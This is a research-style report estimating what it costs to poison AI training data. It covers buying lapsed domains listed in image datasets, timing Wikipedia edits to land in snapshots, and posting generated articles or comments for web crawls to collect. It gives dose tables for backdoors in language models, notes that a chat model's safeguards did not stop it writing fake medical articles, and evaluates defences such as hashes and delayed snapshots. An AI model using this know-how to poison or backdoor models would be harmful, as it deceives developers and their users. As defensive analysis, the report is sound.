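| LAION-2B-multi (2022) | 2.27 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 | 0.2 cents |
| LAION-1B-nolang (2022) | 1.27 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 | 0.4 cents |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 0.1 cents |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 0.5 cents |
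| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 | 7 cents |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,640 | 38 cents |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,420 | 23 cents |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | $1.64 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | $5.21 |

The price of each image an attacker buys depends much more on the dataset's size than on the share of its images that are for sale. A huge dataset tends to list many images from the same site, so each domain purchase brings more of them. Carlini and colleagues stress that older datasets are easier to poison, and a larger percentage of their images can be bought. PubFig's buyable share is about six times that of LAION-400M, but each of its images costs around a thousand times as much. An attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned images would therefore pay less to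 target a big modern dataset.

The first few domains an attacker buys provide the most images per dollar. At Google Domains' July 2023 rates, $60 bought control of 0.01% of a dataset, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M (0.15 cents each) or 75,000 in COYO-700M (0.08 cents each). The attacker has to pay the $60 again each year to keep the domains.

Downloading a dataset as soon as it comes out doesn't avoid the problem. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the first domains they visited had expired by the time they finished.

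### Who would have received the poison?

To find out whether anyone still downloaded the ten datasets, the team bought six domains from each, choosing the three available domains with the most images and three more at random. In the 2023 workshop talk *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini said these purchases gave the team control over 0.01% of each dataset. For a year from August 2022, their server logged every request for the old images and returned an error, so nobody received an altered picture.

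The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them unrelated to the datasets. The team counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images that the team controlled, including some from each of the six domains. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC-3M, 64 of 2,401 monthly visitors met these criteria.

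The paper reports over 800 downloads, across all the datasets, that could have been poisoned. It gives the period as six months in one place and twelve in another. Its monthly minimums add up to 82 downloads, which fits the longer period better. The true number is probably higher, because people rarely download the billion-image datasets whole. They take subsets, such as LAION-Aesthetics, and the 90% rule excludes most of them.

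LAION-400M had at least ten downloads a month, so an attacker spending $60 a year to poison it would have paid at most 50 cents per poisoned copy.

### Tests on an image model

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of such images by altering their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and developers use them to sort and filter images.

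In the first test, the team picked ten labels, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 images on buyable domains with that word in the caption and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. They wanted the trained model to give that picture the chosen label, and it did so for six of the ten labels. In the second test, they chose ten harmless pictures and used each one to replace 1,000 images that the dataset marked as unsafe. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then wrongly flagged nine of the ten.

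The attack on each target used only 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. Buying the domains for all ten targets in a test would have cost at most $1,000, which is $100 per target or 10 cents per image. This maximum price per image is almost 70 times that of the cheapest images in LAION-400M. The attacker can't change the captions, so they have to find domains whose images already have suitable ones.

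The success rates are rough because they come from ten targets per test and one training run. The poison was also crude, since a developer who removes repeated images would probably catch 1,000 copies of the same picture. The harm is narrow, because the model misreads one chosen picture and may behave normally otherwise. Still, an attacker could use this to make a filter wrongly flag and suppress that picture.

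### Has anyone done this?

The attack had been possible for years, so the team searched for anyone who had already carried it out. They looked for domains whose images and ownership had both changed since the dataset's release.

The original CC-3M images were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, the comparison produced one match, a squatter's site that returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison using cryptographic hashes produced two more. In both cases, the registration had lapsed but the owner was the same, and the site had only saved its images in a different form.

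For LAION-400M, the team had only embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the original images made by a CLIP model. By August 2022, 183 million images (45% of the dataset) across 4.2 million domains had changed by this measure. They checked a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked either dataset on a large scale by then. It is weaker evidence against small attacks, the kind that cost $60, because the CC-3M search skipped domains with ten images or fewer and the LAION search covered roughly one changed domain in a thousand. An attacker who had served poisoned images for a few months and then stopped could also have escaped notice.

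### Hashes and the data they throw away

Discarding every file that doesn't match its cryptographic hash stops the attack completely and takes very little computation. The largest term in the defender's formula is V, the good data lost by mistake, because websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, and any change breaks the match.

Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC-3M from 2018 and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, though nothing in the team's search suggests that any were poisoned. By the estimate in the table, an attacker with $1,000 could have replaced about 2,600 images in this dataset. A developer enforcing the hashes would therefore lose nearly 700 usable images for each one the attacker could have poisoned.

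People who download a dataset soon after its release should lose less than those who wait five years, but it is hard to say how much less. In LAION-400M, 175 million images already differed from the originals in April 2022, five months after the version the team used as its baseline, and only 8 million more differed by August. This slowdown suggests that much of the difference came from how the copies were processed rather than from websites editing their pictures.

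A perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of the data, and COYO-700M includes one for each picture. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's, so perceptual hashes offer little protection against a deliberate attack.

Hashes also don't help if nobody checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. Larger datasets were easier to fix, because a single program, img2dataset, accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The team added an option to img2dataset that verifies hashes, and six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, then published hashes for their images. However, hashes added years later are only as trustworthy as the copy of the images used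 to make them.

The check is still optional. According to Carlini and colleagues, the makers of LAION-400M left the choice to users because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

### Is it a real vulnerability?

The reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper and valued its measurements, but had doubts about the attack. They wrote that it works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it doesn't reveal a new kind of weakness or a fundamental flaw in any established defence.

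Carlini and colleagues replied that this describes every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more had come out without hashes even after their warning. They compared the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a website's database through an ordinary form. SQL injection is still a problem because programmers know how to prevent it but don't always do so.

The claim about every large dataset is a little too strong, since *DataComp* (2023) provides a SHA-256 hash for each image and describes it as a safeguard against poisoning. But the paper's argument is still stronger than the objection, mainly because of its CC-3M result. The objection would be convincing if carelessness were the only reason developers left out hash checks. Because the check can shrink a dataset to a third of its original size, developers who know about the attack may still skip the check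 and remain vulnerable.

### Prices and datasets since 2023

Domain prices have gone up, but too little to deter anyone. Verisign, which runs .com, raised the yearly wholesale fee from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November 2026, as Murphy's *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed* (2026) had reported in April. The .net fee will go from $10.91 to $12.00 in March 2027, according to Murphy's *.net prices going up* (2026). *Verisign Starts a Four-Year .com Price Cycle* (webhosting.today, 2026) calculates that the .com fee will reach about $13.45 by 2029 if Verisign uses every increase its contract allows. That is 31% above the old fee, and the same percentage rise would increase the cost of a $60 attack to $79.

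The supply of useful domains is less certain, because nobody seems to have repeated the count of expired domains in these datasets since 2023. More of the listed domains will have expired by now, but resellers and others have had several years to buy the best ones.

People still download images from lists of web addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a recent crawl that tried 372 million addresses from DataComp and got a file from 76.1% of them. Only about 40% of the addresses yielded a usable image, mostly because many pictures were too small. A poisoned picture of ordinary size would pass that size check.

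The 24% that failed doesn't measure how much an attacker could buy, because many dead links point to deleted files on sites that still have an owner. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links it tried were dead, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that expired domains hosted at most 0.55% of the images in any of LAION-5B's three parts.

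Publishers now differ in how much protection they offer. DataComp's full collection, CommonPool, lists 12.8 billion images, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) confirms that it comes as a table of addresses, captions and image hashes, with a download script. Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, still comes as addresses and labels. *Theia* (2026) describes a custom program for downloading 100,000 of those photographs, which rejects partial files and error pages disguised as pictures. The program would still accept a complete picture from a domain's new owner.

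*Public Domain 12M* (2024) takes the safest approach. Its maintainers store the images themselves, in part because other people can change what a link on the open web leads to. They pay for storage and downloads, but they never lose a good image to a hash mismatch. They can do this because they believe the images are in the public domain, a restriction that severely limits the dataset's size. Even with the other 25 million images in their source archive, they would have less than 0.3% as many as CommonPool.

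### What carries over to text

Most text corpora are built from stored copies of web pages, so someone who buys an expired domain now has to wait for the next crawl, and then for a developer to use it. The buyer can't change anything in Common Crawl's October 2026 release, which has 2.16 billion pages, or in Dolma 3. An attacker who targets image datasets, by contrast, can change what developers download from a list of image URLs published years ago.

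In return, the buyer of a text site has much more control. The buyer writes the whole page, with no fixed caption to work around, and can leave it up until the crawler arrives.

The crawler may also give an old domain higher priority than a new one, because the links it still has from other sites raise its harmonic centrality. However, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found that Common Crawl had already fetched nearly all the known pages on most sites, so extra links may add little for a small site.

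Links do little to help a page pass the quality filters once it has been crawled. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Choosing sites by centrality gave between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as choosing at random, depending on the quality classifier. Ostendorff suggests sampling about three pages from each site, then crawling the best-scoring sites in depth. This collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same shallow depth, but it could also favour a domain that an attacker has bought and filled with well-written false content.

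Nobody has measured the inclusion probability for pages on bought domains. If they passed the filters at the same 7.2% rate as ordinary pages in the comment simulation, a buyer would need about 3,500 crawled pages to get 250 into the corpus. One or a few domains could hold that many pages, but one or two blocklist entries could then undo the attack.

The price per domain depends on how much the attacker cares about links. A name nobody else wants costs little more than the wholesale fee. Names with a good history go to auction, where training-data attackers would bid against search spammers and other criminals. Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) traced one criminal group that paid over $430,000 for roughly 160 such domains, or about $2,700 each. That is about 245 times the current wholesale fee for a .com, but the group was also paying for visitors,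 which someone poisoning a crawl doesn't need.

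## What does it cost to attack through Wikipedia snapshots?

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles for free, often without an account. An attacker therefore doesn't need to buy a domain, but volunteers can undo the edit at any time. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker leaves them little time to do so by making the edit shortly before Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, copies the article into a snapshot.

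If a stranger adds a false safety claim to the article on bicycle chains at 2:00 and the snapshot program copies the article at 2:10, the snapshot will keep the claim even if a volunteer removes it from the article at 2:20. The next snapshot will contain the corrected article, but that doesn't help a developer who has already downloaded the earlier one. Developers depend on these copies because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. Over 75% of the training words for BERT, an early language model, came from English Wikipedia, and its developers advised others to download the latest snapshot.

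### Why the copying times were predictable

In 2022, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in numerical order, and the whole run took nearly a day. Wikimedia published each run's progress live. The speed hardly changed between runs, so a program that reached an article six hours into one run would reach it about six hours into the next.

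Carlini and colleagues measured how well an outsider could use this pattern. Wikimedia doesn't publish when it copied each article, so they estimated the time from which edits the snapshot included and which it missed. Their predictions for the next run were usually off by about half an hour, and the estimated copying times they checked them against had a similar uncertainty. They concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of the true copying time.

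The study made no edits to Wikipedia and worked from its public edit history. Planting bad edits and timing their removal would have given more accurate results, but the team considered that unethical. Before publishing, the team reported the vulnerability to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it.

### How they arrived at 6.5%

An attacker has to make an edit before the snapshot, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to revert it. To estimate how quickly volunteers revert edits, the team identified reversions among all edits from January 2021 to June 2022, using phrases that editors commonly write in their comments. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it, and measured the time between the two. About 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes, and 32% took more than an hour.

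The small difference between those two percentages helps the attacker. Vandalism that survives its first half hour will probably survive the next, so an attacker can edit somewhat early, with little added risk of a revert, to avoid missing the snapshot and wasting the attempt.

The team combined both risks in one formula:

Success rate = average over all articles of (chance that the edit survives until copying) × (1 if the edit comes before copying, 0 if it comes after)

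"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" conservatively estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. This was the highest success rate found by shifting every edit earlier or later by the same amount.

The published figure is very conservative. For each article, the team knew only an interval in which the copying must have happened. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the start of that interval, but they also required it to survive until the end. A real edit only has to be in place when the article is copied, at some point within the interval. If every edit were made an hour before copying, about 32% would survive long enough to be copied, which is five times the published figure. That number is too high because some edits would come too late, but the true rate for ordinary vandalism could well lie between the two.

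### What would a campaign cost?

In the attacker's cost formula, 6.5% is the inclusion probability p, but this covers only inclusion in the snapshot. The developer may still filter out the text or leave Wikipedia out of the training data. The table applies both rates to the doses from the poisoning experiments. The second row assumes edits of 50 tokens, about the length of the comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues.

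| Dose that must reach the snapshot | Edits needed if 6.5% get in | Edits needed if 32% get in |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents (gibberish backdoor, counting documents) | 3,850 | 780 |
| 8,400 short edits (the same backdoor, counting tokens) | 129,000 | 26,000 |
| 2,500 documents (command-running backdoor that rarely worked) | 38,500 | 7,800 |
| 500,000 documents (command-running backdoor that worked often) | 7.7 million | 1.6 million |

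The Wikimedia developer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 174,012 edits to English Wikipedia on 15 March 2026, including edits to discussion and other non-article pages. The smallest campaign in the table would add about 2% to a day's edits. The largest would need more edits than the roughly 7 million articles English Wikipedia now has, so an attacker would have to edit some articles repeatedly.

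Edits are free, so most of the cost is labour. If each edit takes five minutes at $15 an hour, it costs $1.25, and the smallest campaign costs about $4,800 at the lower success rate or $980 at the higher one. Each poisoned article that reaches the snapshot then costs $19 or $4, thousands of times the 0.15 cents an attacker would pay for an image in LAION-400M. These estimates are only illustrative, and software could greatly reduce the labour.

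Time limits the attacker more than money does. At five minutes each, 3,850 edits take about 320 hours, but copying Wikipedia for the snapshot took less than 24, so the attacker would need either at least 14 people working around the clock or a program to make the edits. Spreading the work over several months doesn't help, because edits that volunteers have reverted won't be in the next snapshot.

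The attacker also needs many accounts or internet addresses, since Wikipedia limits how fast each one can edit and bans vandals. *HelloFresh* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on Wikipedia edits, reports that volunteers and their tools reverted about 300,000 of the roughly 7 million edits made in January 2024, or some 9,700 a day. The campaign could be visible, because reverting another 3,850 bad edits in one day would raise the daily number of reverts by 40%.

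### What the 6.5% leaves out

Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, because of rate limits and bans. Their data also can't include edits that were stopped before publication. Wikipedia's filters block some edits that match known patterns of abuse, and some pages are closed to new editors. According to *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a ticket on Wikimedia's public project tracker, bots revert some published edits within seconds. Volunteers who watch the list of recent changes catch others within minutes, and the rest may last days or longer. In April 2025, Wikimedia's researchers proposed measuring how much each layer catches on different wikis.

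The last layer includes volunteers who investigate an account after noticing other suspicious edits from it, so one discovery can lead them to undo many edits. The chance of success probably falls as the campaign grows. An attacker who wants to alter ten articles may succeed more often than average, while one who wants to alter ten thousand will probably succeed less often.

The estimate also doesn't account for which snapshot a developer will use. Dolma 3 contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so an attacker who had poisoned only the April snapshot would have missed it. Covering a year of monthly snapshots would take 12 campaigns, or about 46,000 edits for the smallest dose. An attacker who poisoned a snapshot that stayed popular could reach more developers with one campaign. Kamali (2025) complained in *Introducing Wikipedia Monthly* that the official Wikipedia dataset on Hugging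 Face, a site where developers share models and data, was last updated in 2023.

Other omissions make the attack look harder than it is. The calculation assumes one attempt per article, but a persistent attacker could repeat an edit after each reversion. It also uses survival times only from edits that somebody eventually reverted, so it leaves out edits that nobody ever notices, which are the most useful to an attacker.

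### Slow reversions and edits that need no timing

Volunteers have long removed typical vandalism quickly. *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) found that it lasted a median of four minutes on English Wikipedia, and Carlini and colleagues found a median of about five minutes for the reversions they studied. But their average was 2.5 hours, because a minority of edits last far longer.

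Recent counts suggest that this minority is large. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike*, a 2026 ticket about detecting reversions, engineers first found that only 55% of reverted edits across Wikimedia's sites had lasted less than 48 hours. A colleague then checked a sample of the slower cases on English Wikipedia, and half weren't real reversions. Counting only edits that Wikipedia's software had tagged as reverted, which it has done since 2020, raised the share to 70% across all sites and 78% on the Wikipedias.

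Edits from new accounts, which an attacker would probably use, show much the same pattern. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) followed newcomers over 14-day periods and found 16,381 article edits tagged as reverted. Of these, 12,666 (roughly 77%) were undone within 48 hours. The newcomers undid 1,375 of those themselves, so other people caught somewhat fewer.

According to the same Wikimedia ticket, 12% of tagged edits on the Wikipedias were still in place when the month ended and were reverted in a later month. Wikimedia now starts its snapshots at the beginning of each month, so most of these edits were probably live when a snapshot would have copied them, without their authors needing to time them.

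The 12% figure is not the share of untimed vandalism that gets in, because a late reversion often means that Wikipedia's rules or the situation changed, not that the edit was bad from the start. Crude vandalism still disappears too quickly to reach a snapshot without good timing, but an attacker who can write something plausible may not need frontrunning.

A study of American politicians' pages around the 2024 election supports this. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and Juneja (2026) found that editors responded quickly to the riskiest edits, while problematic edits that were less obviously risky could remain for long periods. Only about 1% of the edits they checked by hand contained overt misinformation, and most of those cases involved biased language, not factual errors. Belief manipulation needs this kind of biased language. A paragraph that slightly favours Boeing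 is harder to spot than gibberish and could stay up through several monthly snapshots.

### Smaller languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated their analysis on 35 other language editions. The share of articles an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one.

Smaller editions are more vulnerable mainly because their snapshots are easier to predict. A small edition takes less time to copy and its size changes little between runs, so the timing varies less. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, were about as vulnerable as the English edition.

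The lowest estimates are probably too low. On a quiet wiki, days can pass between edits, so the edit history gives only a wide interval for when a page was copied. The team's cautious method requires a planted edit to survive that whole interval. They name Slovak and Slovenian as editions where this produced very small estimates. An edition could look safe in this analysis because it has few active editors, even though that also leaves fewer people to revert a malicious edit.

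Automatic protection also varies by language. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool built to help volunteers find bad edits and trained on data from 47 languages. Wikipedia had articles in 342 languages in late 2025, according to the Pew Research Center, so the tool wasn't trained on almost 300 of them, though it may still work in some of those.

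The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition is a poor guide to how many people maintain them. Pew cites Lsjbot, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson that writes articles in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. A developer who chooses languages by the size of their Wikipedias could end up relying on editions with many pages and few people checking them.

Developers also rely more on Wikipedia in these languages because less other text is available. The multilingual version of BERT was trained only on the 104 largest Wikipedia editions. In English, Wikipedia makes up only a tiny share of a modern corpus, so the poisoned text from a successful attack would be mixed with trillions of other tokens. The same number of poisoned articles would make up a much larger share of a small language's corpus, which matters for any attack whose effect depends on the percentage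 of poisoned data.

### Copying articles in random order

One defence is to copy the articles in random order over a full day. The attacker then knows the day but not the hour, and has to keep an edit in place for much longer to be sure that the program copies it. Carlini and colleagues estimate the share of bad edits that this would keep out from the average reversion time of 2.5 hours:

Share kept out = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

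This is a little too optimistic, because an average hides the edits that last longest. By the paper's figures, about 10% of reverted edits last more than a day, and random order can't stop any of those. Another 22% last between an hour and a day. The paper doesn't give an average for this group, but if we assume six hours, a quarter of them get in, adding 5.5% of the total. The defence would then keep out about 84% of reverted edits.

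With random order, roughly 10% to 16% of bad edits still get through, compared with the 32% of edits that survive for an hour. By that comparison, random order cuts the attacker's success by a factor of two or three. The 6.5% estimate for an undefended Wikipedia is a less fair baseline because it is a cautious minimum, while the other figures are rough estimates of what would actually happen.

An attacker with several accounts can weaken this protection by restoring an edit each time a volunteer removes it. If the edit lasts 2.5 hours each time and the attacker restores it four times, it is live for 12.5 of the 24 hours, and the share of such edits kept out of the snapshot falls to 48%. Volunteers would probably start watching the page or lock it before then.

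Copying articles in random order takes Wikimedia very little extra work, because it copies the same articles either way. Spreading the snapshot over more than a day would protect more articles, but their copies would then differ more in age.

### Waiting before publishing

The other proposal is to copy each article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections trusted editors have made in the meantime. The corrections must come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

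According to Carlini and colleagues, volunteers catch 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day before copying an edit would reduce the share that survives from 50% to 10%, a fivefold cut. However, the 50% assumes that the attacker edits five minutes before the page is copied, and the team's own predictions of copying times were less precise than that. If the attacker edits an hour before, 32% of edits survive, and the cut is about threefold.

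German Wikipedia offers a check on the English estimate, because established users there review edits whether or not they turn out to be bad. For June 2024, *Page review statistics* (2024) gave a median wait of 29 minutes for edits by people who weren't logged in. Reviewers reached 90% of these edits within 15 hours and 23 minutes, and 95% within three days and 15 hours. A one-day wait would thus have covered between 90% and 95%, which agrees well with the English estimate. Waiting longer brings little further benefit, since another two and a half days would have added at most five percentage points.

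The 2026 figures for all Wikipedias are less encouraging. If 22% of reverted edits last more than 48 hours, a two-day wait would miss them. Many of these are probably harmless edits that went out of date, so the share of malicious edits that get through should be lower than 22%.

Stale data is hardly a problem here. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, says that using a snapshot is "usually fine" for pretraining, and developers who accept a three-year-old copy of Wikipedia won't mind a further one-day delay. The main burden falls on the volunteers, who have to find the bad edits before the wait ends. Neither defence works against a bad edit that the volunteers read and accept.

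Developers can do this themselves without waiting for Wikimedia. The full edit history is public, so they can take an older version of each article and skip any edit that someone later reverted. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how Wikipedia regulates itself, shows that this kind of cleaning is possible on a large scale. The project processed all 153.6 million revisions of French Wikipedia's articles up to April 2026, and excluded 9% of them from its text comparison because they were reverted edits or the reversions themselves.

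### Wikimedia's snapshots in 2026

Wikimedia has changed its snapshot process since the 2022 study, though apparently not to stop poisoning. In January 2026, it began publishing a new kind of export alongside the old snapshots and reduced both to once a month (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The run due on 20 January never started, surprising people whose software relied on it. The new schedule halves the number of snapshot dates an attacker can target each year.

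The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now recommends the new exports over the old XML files. But the old system still produces a file that is convenient for building a text corpus because it contains current articles and templates without discussion pages or past versions. The engineers have no plan to remove it. The 2022 attack may still work if the old system still copies articles in numerical order, but nobody seems to have repeated the timing study.

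The new exports instead take their text from a central table of revisions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. New edits reach the table about an hour after they are made, and the engineers designed daily and monthly checks for anything missing, as they explain in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*.

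How this affects frontrunning depends on when the export stops including new edits. If the cutoff is the same for every article, the attacker no longer has to predict thousands of separate copying times. But all the edits then have to go live shortly before that cutoff, and volunteers would notice thousands of bad edits in an hour more easily than the same number spread over a day. A shared cutoff would therefore make it easier to alter a few articles but harder to alter many.

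In these tickets, the engineers discuss completeness, reliability and file formats, but not random order or a waiting period, so it is unclear whether Wikimedia has adopted either defence. The new exports come with SHA-256 hashes, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* describes as a way to verify the files. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since Wikimedia made it, but not whether Wikimedia copied a false claim into it.

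Adding a waiting period should now take fairly little work. The engineers are building a separate table that records each day which edits people have reverted in the past 90 days. Wikimedia could use it to remove those edits from an export before publishing. In a test of the detection step, a query covering 90 days of English Wikipedia took 54 seconds.

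## What does it cost to write poisoned text and get it into a crawl?

Someone who buys a lapsed domain or edits Wikipedia takes over a page that developers already copy. An attacker can also write new text and put it wherever the open web allows, such as in the bicycle guide's comment box or on a new website. That attacker pays both to write the text and to get it into a training corpus, but writing is so cheap that it barely affects the total.

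### Writing the text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular open training corpus that includes text from Common Crawl. The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, to write fake medical articles that contradicted accepted practice, and its safeguards didn't stop them. They produced 150,000 articles in 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

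In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and the trained model's harmful output rose by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, or a quarter of a cent each.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* similarly puts the cost of 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens, at under $100, or less than 0.2 cents each. Alber and colleagues also estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

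The Llama 2 estimate uses a fixed poison rate of 0.001%, so the number of articles grows with the corpus. If a fixed number of documents is enough, as the pretraining experiments suggest, the attacker could write far fewer. Writing the text costs little either way, since even 0.001% of the Dolma 3 mix is only 59 million tokens, which would cost about $300 at the same $5 per million.

Those are GPT-3.5-era prices, and the cost today depends on the model's price. For example, a 500-token article costs 0.05 cents at $1 per million tokens and 1.25 cents at $25, so the 2,000 vaccine articles would cost between $1 and $25. An attacker can probably stay near the bottom of that range, since a model as weak as GPT-3.5-turbo was good enough for the original experiment.

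Some of this cheap text will be useless to an attacker. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed deliberately faulty text and code to AI crawlers. Three reviewers read 322 of its documents and found errors in only 68%. If an attacker's articles failed that often, each usable one would cost about 50% more, which is still under half a cent. Writing extra articles would cost less than finding and removing the useless ones. People would have to do that checking, because six language models that applied the same criteria often disagreed with the reviewers.

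Alber and colleagues put their articles directly into the training batches without publishing them online, so the $5 is the cost of an attack in which every article is certain to be in the corpus.

### Getting a comment into the corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated the 0.13% inclusion probability for comments by multiplying the share of pages with comments (3.4%), the share of planted comments that survive extraction (71.9%) and the share of those that then pass the filters (5.5%). To find comments, they searched each stored page's code for traces of comment software. WordPress, a program for running websites, accounts for about 85% of the pages with comments. The team posted comments to their own copy of WordPress and confirmed that the comments appeared in both the page's code and the extracted text.

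The 5.5% is the combined result of three sets of filters:

- Basic rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocklisted addresses passed 28.8% of the pages.
- The English-language filter passed 40.4% of what was left.
- The quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left after that.

A deduplication step made no difference. The paper's introduction gives the overall probability as 0.15%, at which an attacker would need to try about 167,000 pages, rather than about 190,000, to place 250 documents. This change is small compared with the uncertainties below.

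### Counting only pages that take comments

Most of those 190,000 pages have no comment box, so an attacker who skips them needs only about 6,300 posts.

That number still includes many comments on pages in other languages, which the English filter removes. An attacker targeting an English corpus would skip those pages. If English pages pass the other filters at the average rates, the number of posts falls to about 2,600.

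However, a page that shows comments may not accept one from a stranger. Graf and colleagues also counted pages where anyone can post without an account, and these made up 23% of pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883). This share is only a rough guide, because those 372,883 pages outnumber all the pages in the main sample. If it is about right, the attacker has to sort through some 820,000 pages to find enough open ones. The attacker still needs 6,300 posts, as long as comments on open pages survive as often as comments elsewhere.

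A small attack has plenty of open pages to post on. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) describes a release of 2.16 billion pages, which appears to be the one that Graf and colleagues sampled. At the rates they found, about 73 million of those pages have comments and 17 million accept them from anyone. The table compares this supply with the doses used in the poisoning experiments. The writing costs assume $5 per million tokens and new text for every post.

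| Dose that must reach the corpus | Posts needed if all stay up | Share of open pages | Share if one post in ten stays up | Writing cost if all stay up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 comments of 50 tokens (gibberish backdoor, counting documents) | 6,300 | 0.04% | 0.4% | $1.60 |
| 8,400 comments of 50 tokens (the same backdoor, counting tokens) | 212,000 | 1.3% | 13% | $53 |
| 2,500 comments of 200 tokens (command-running backdoor that rarely worked) | 63,000 | 0.4% | 4% | $63 |
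| 500,000 comments of 200 tokens (command-running backdoor that worked often) | 12.6 million | 76% | More than exist | $12,600 |

In the last row, the attacker runs short of open pages before money. Commenting on three-quarters of the open pages in a release would also be very hard to hide. Comments therefore seem like a poor way to deliver a dose that large, unless the attacker spreads the work over years or gets past the account requirements on other sites.

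### Moderators, return visits and other filters

The figure of one post in ten is a guess, because nobody has measured it. Graf and colleagues worked offline and overwrote comments that the sites' owners had already let through, so their estimate leaves out spam blockers, human moderators and closed discussions. If a share m of posts gets past all of these, the attacker needs 6,300/m posts. If m is 1%, that is 630,000 posts, or about 4% of the open pages.

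So moderation that rejects posts one at a time would have to be very good to stop the smallest dose. It could be more effective if it recognised the posts as part of one campaign. Since most of the target sites run WordPress, one update to a widely used spam blocker could cut m almost everywhere at once.

The estimate also assumes the crawler will visit the page, because every page in the sample came from Common Crawl's archive. A new comment enters the crawl only if the crawler returns after it is posted. Return visits are common. In the December 2025 release, 783 million of the 2.16 billion pages had addresses new to Common Crawl, so about 64% were repeats. The same calculation gives 77% for the release described in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

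These shares don't measure how soon the crawler returns to a particular page. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler estimates how fast each page changes and visits static pages less and less often. The crawler might not return to the bicycle guide for a long time, since the guide hasn't changed in years. It should return to a busy discussion page sooner, but someone is probably watching that page for spam.

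Paris and colleagues found that the crawl behaves as if about 40% of domains form a permanent core that the crawler visits every time, while it visits the others only in some crawls. Even in the core, the crawler may skip individual pages. If it returned to only one commented page in five before a developer copied the data, an attacker would need 32,000 posts instead of 6,300. Waiting partly makes up for this, because Dolma 3 and FineWeb each combine about a hundred crawl releases, and a comment that stays up has another chance of being collected in each new release.

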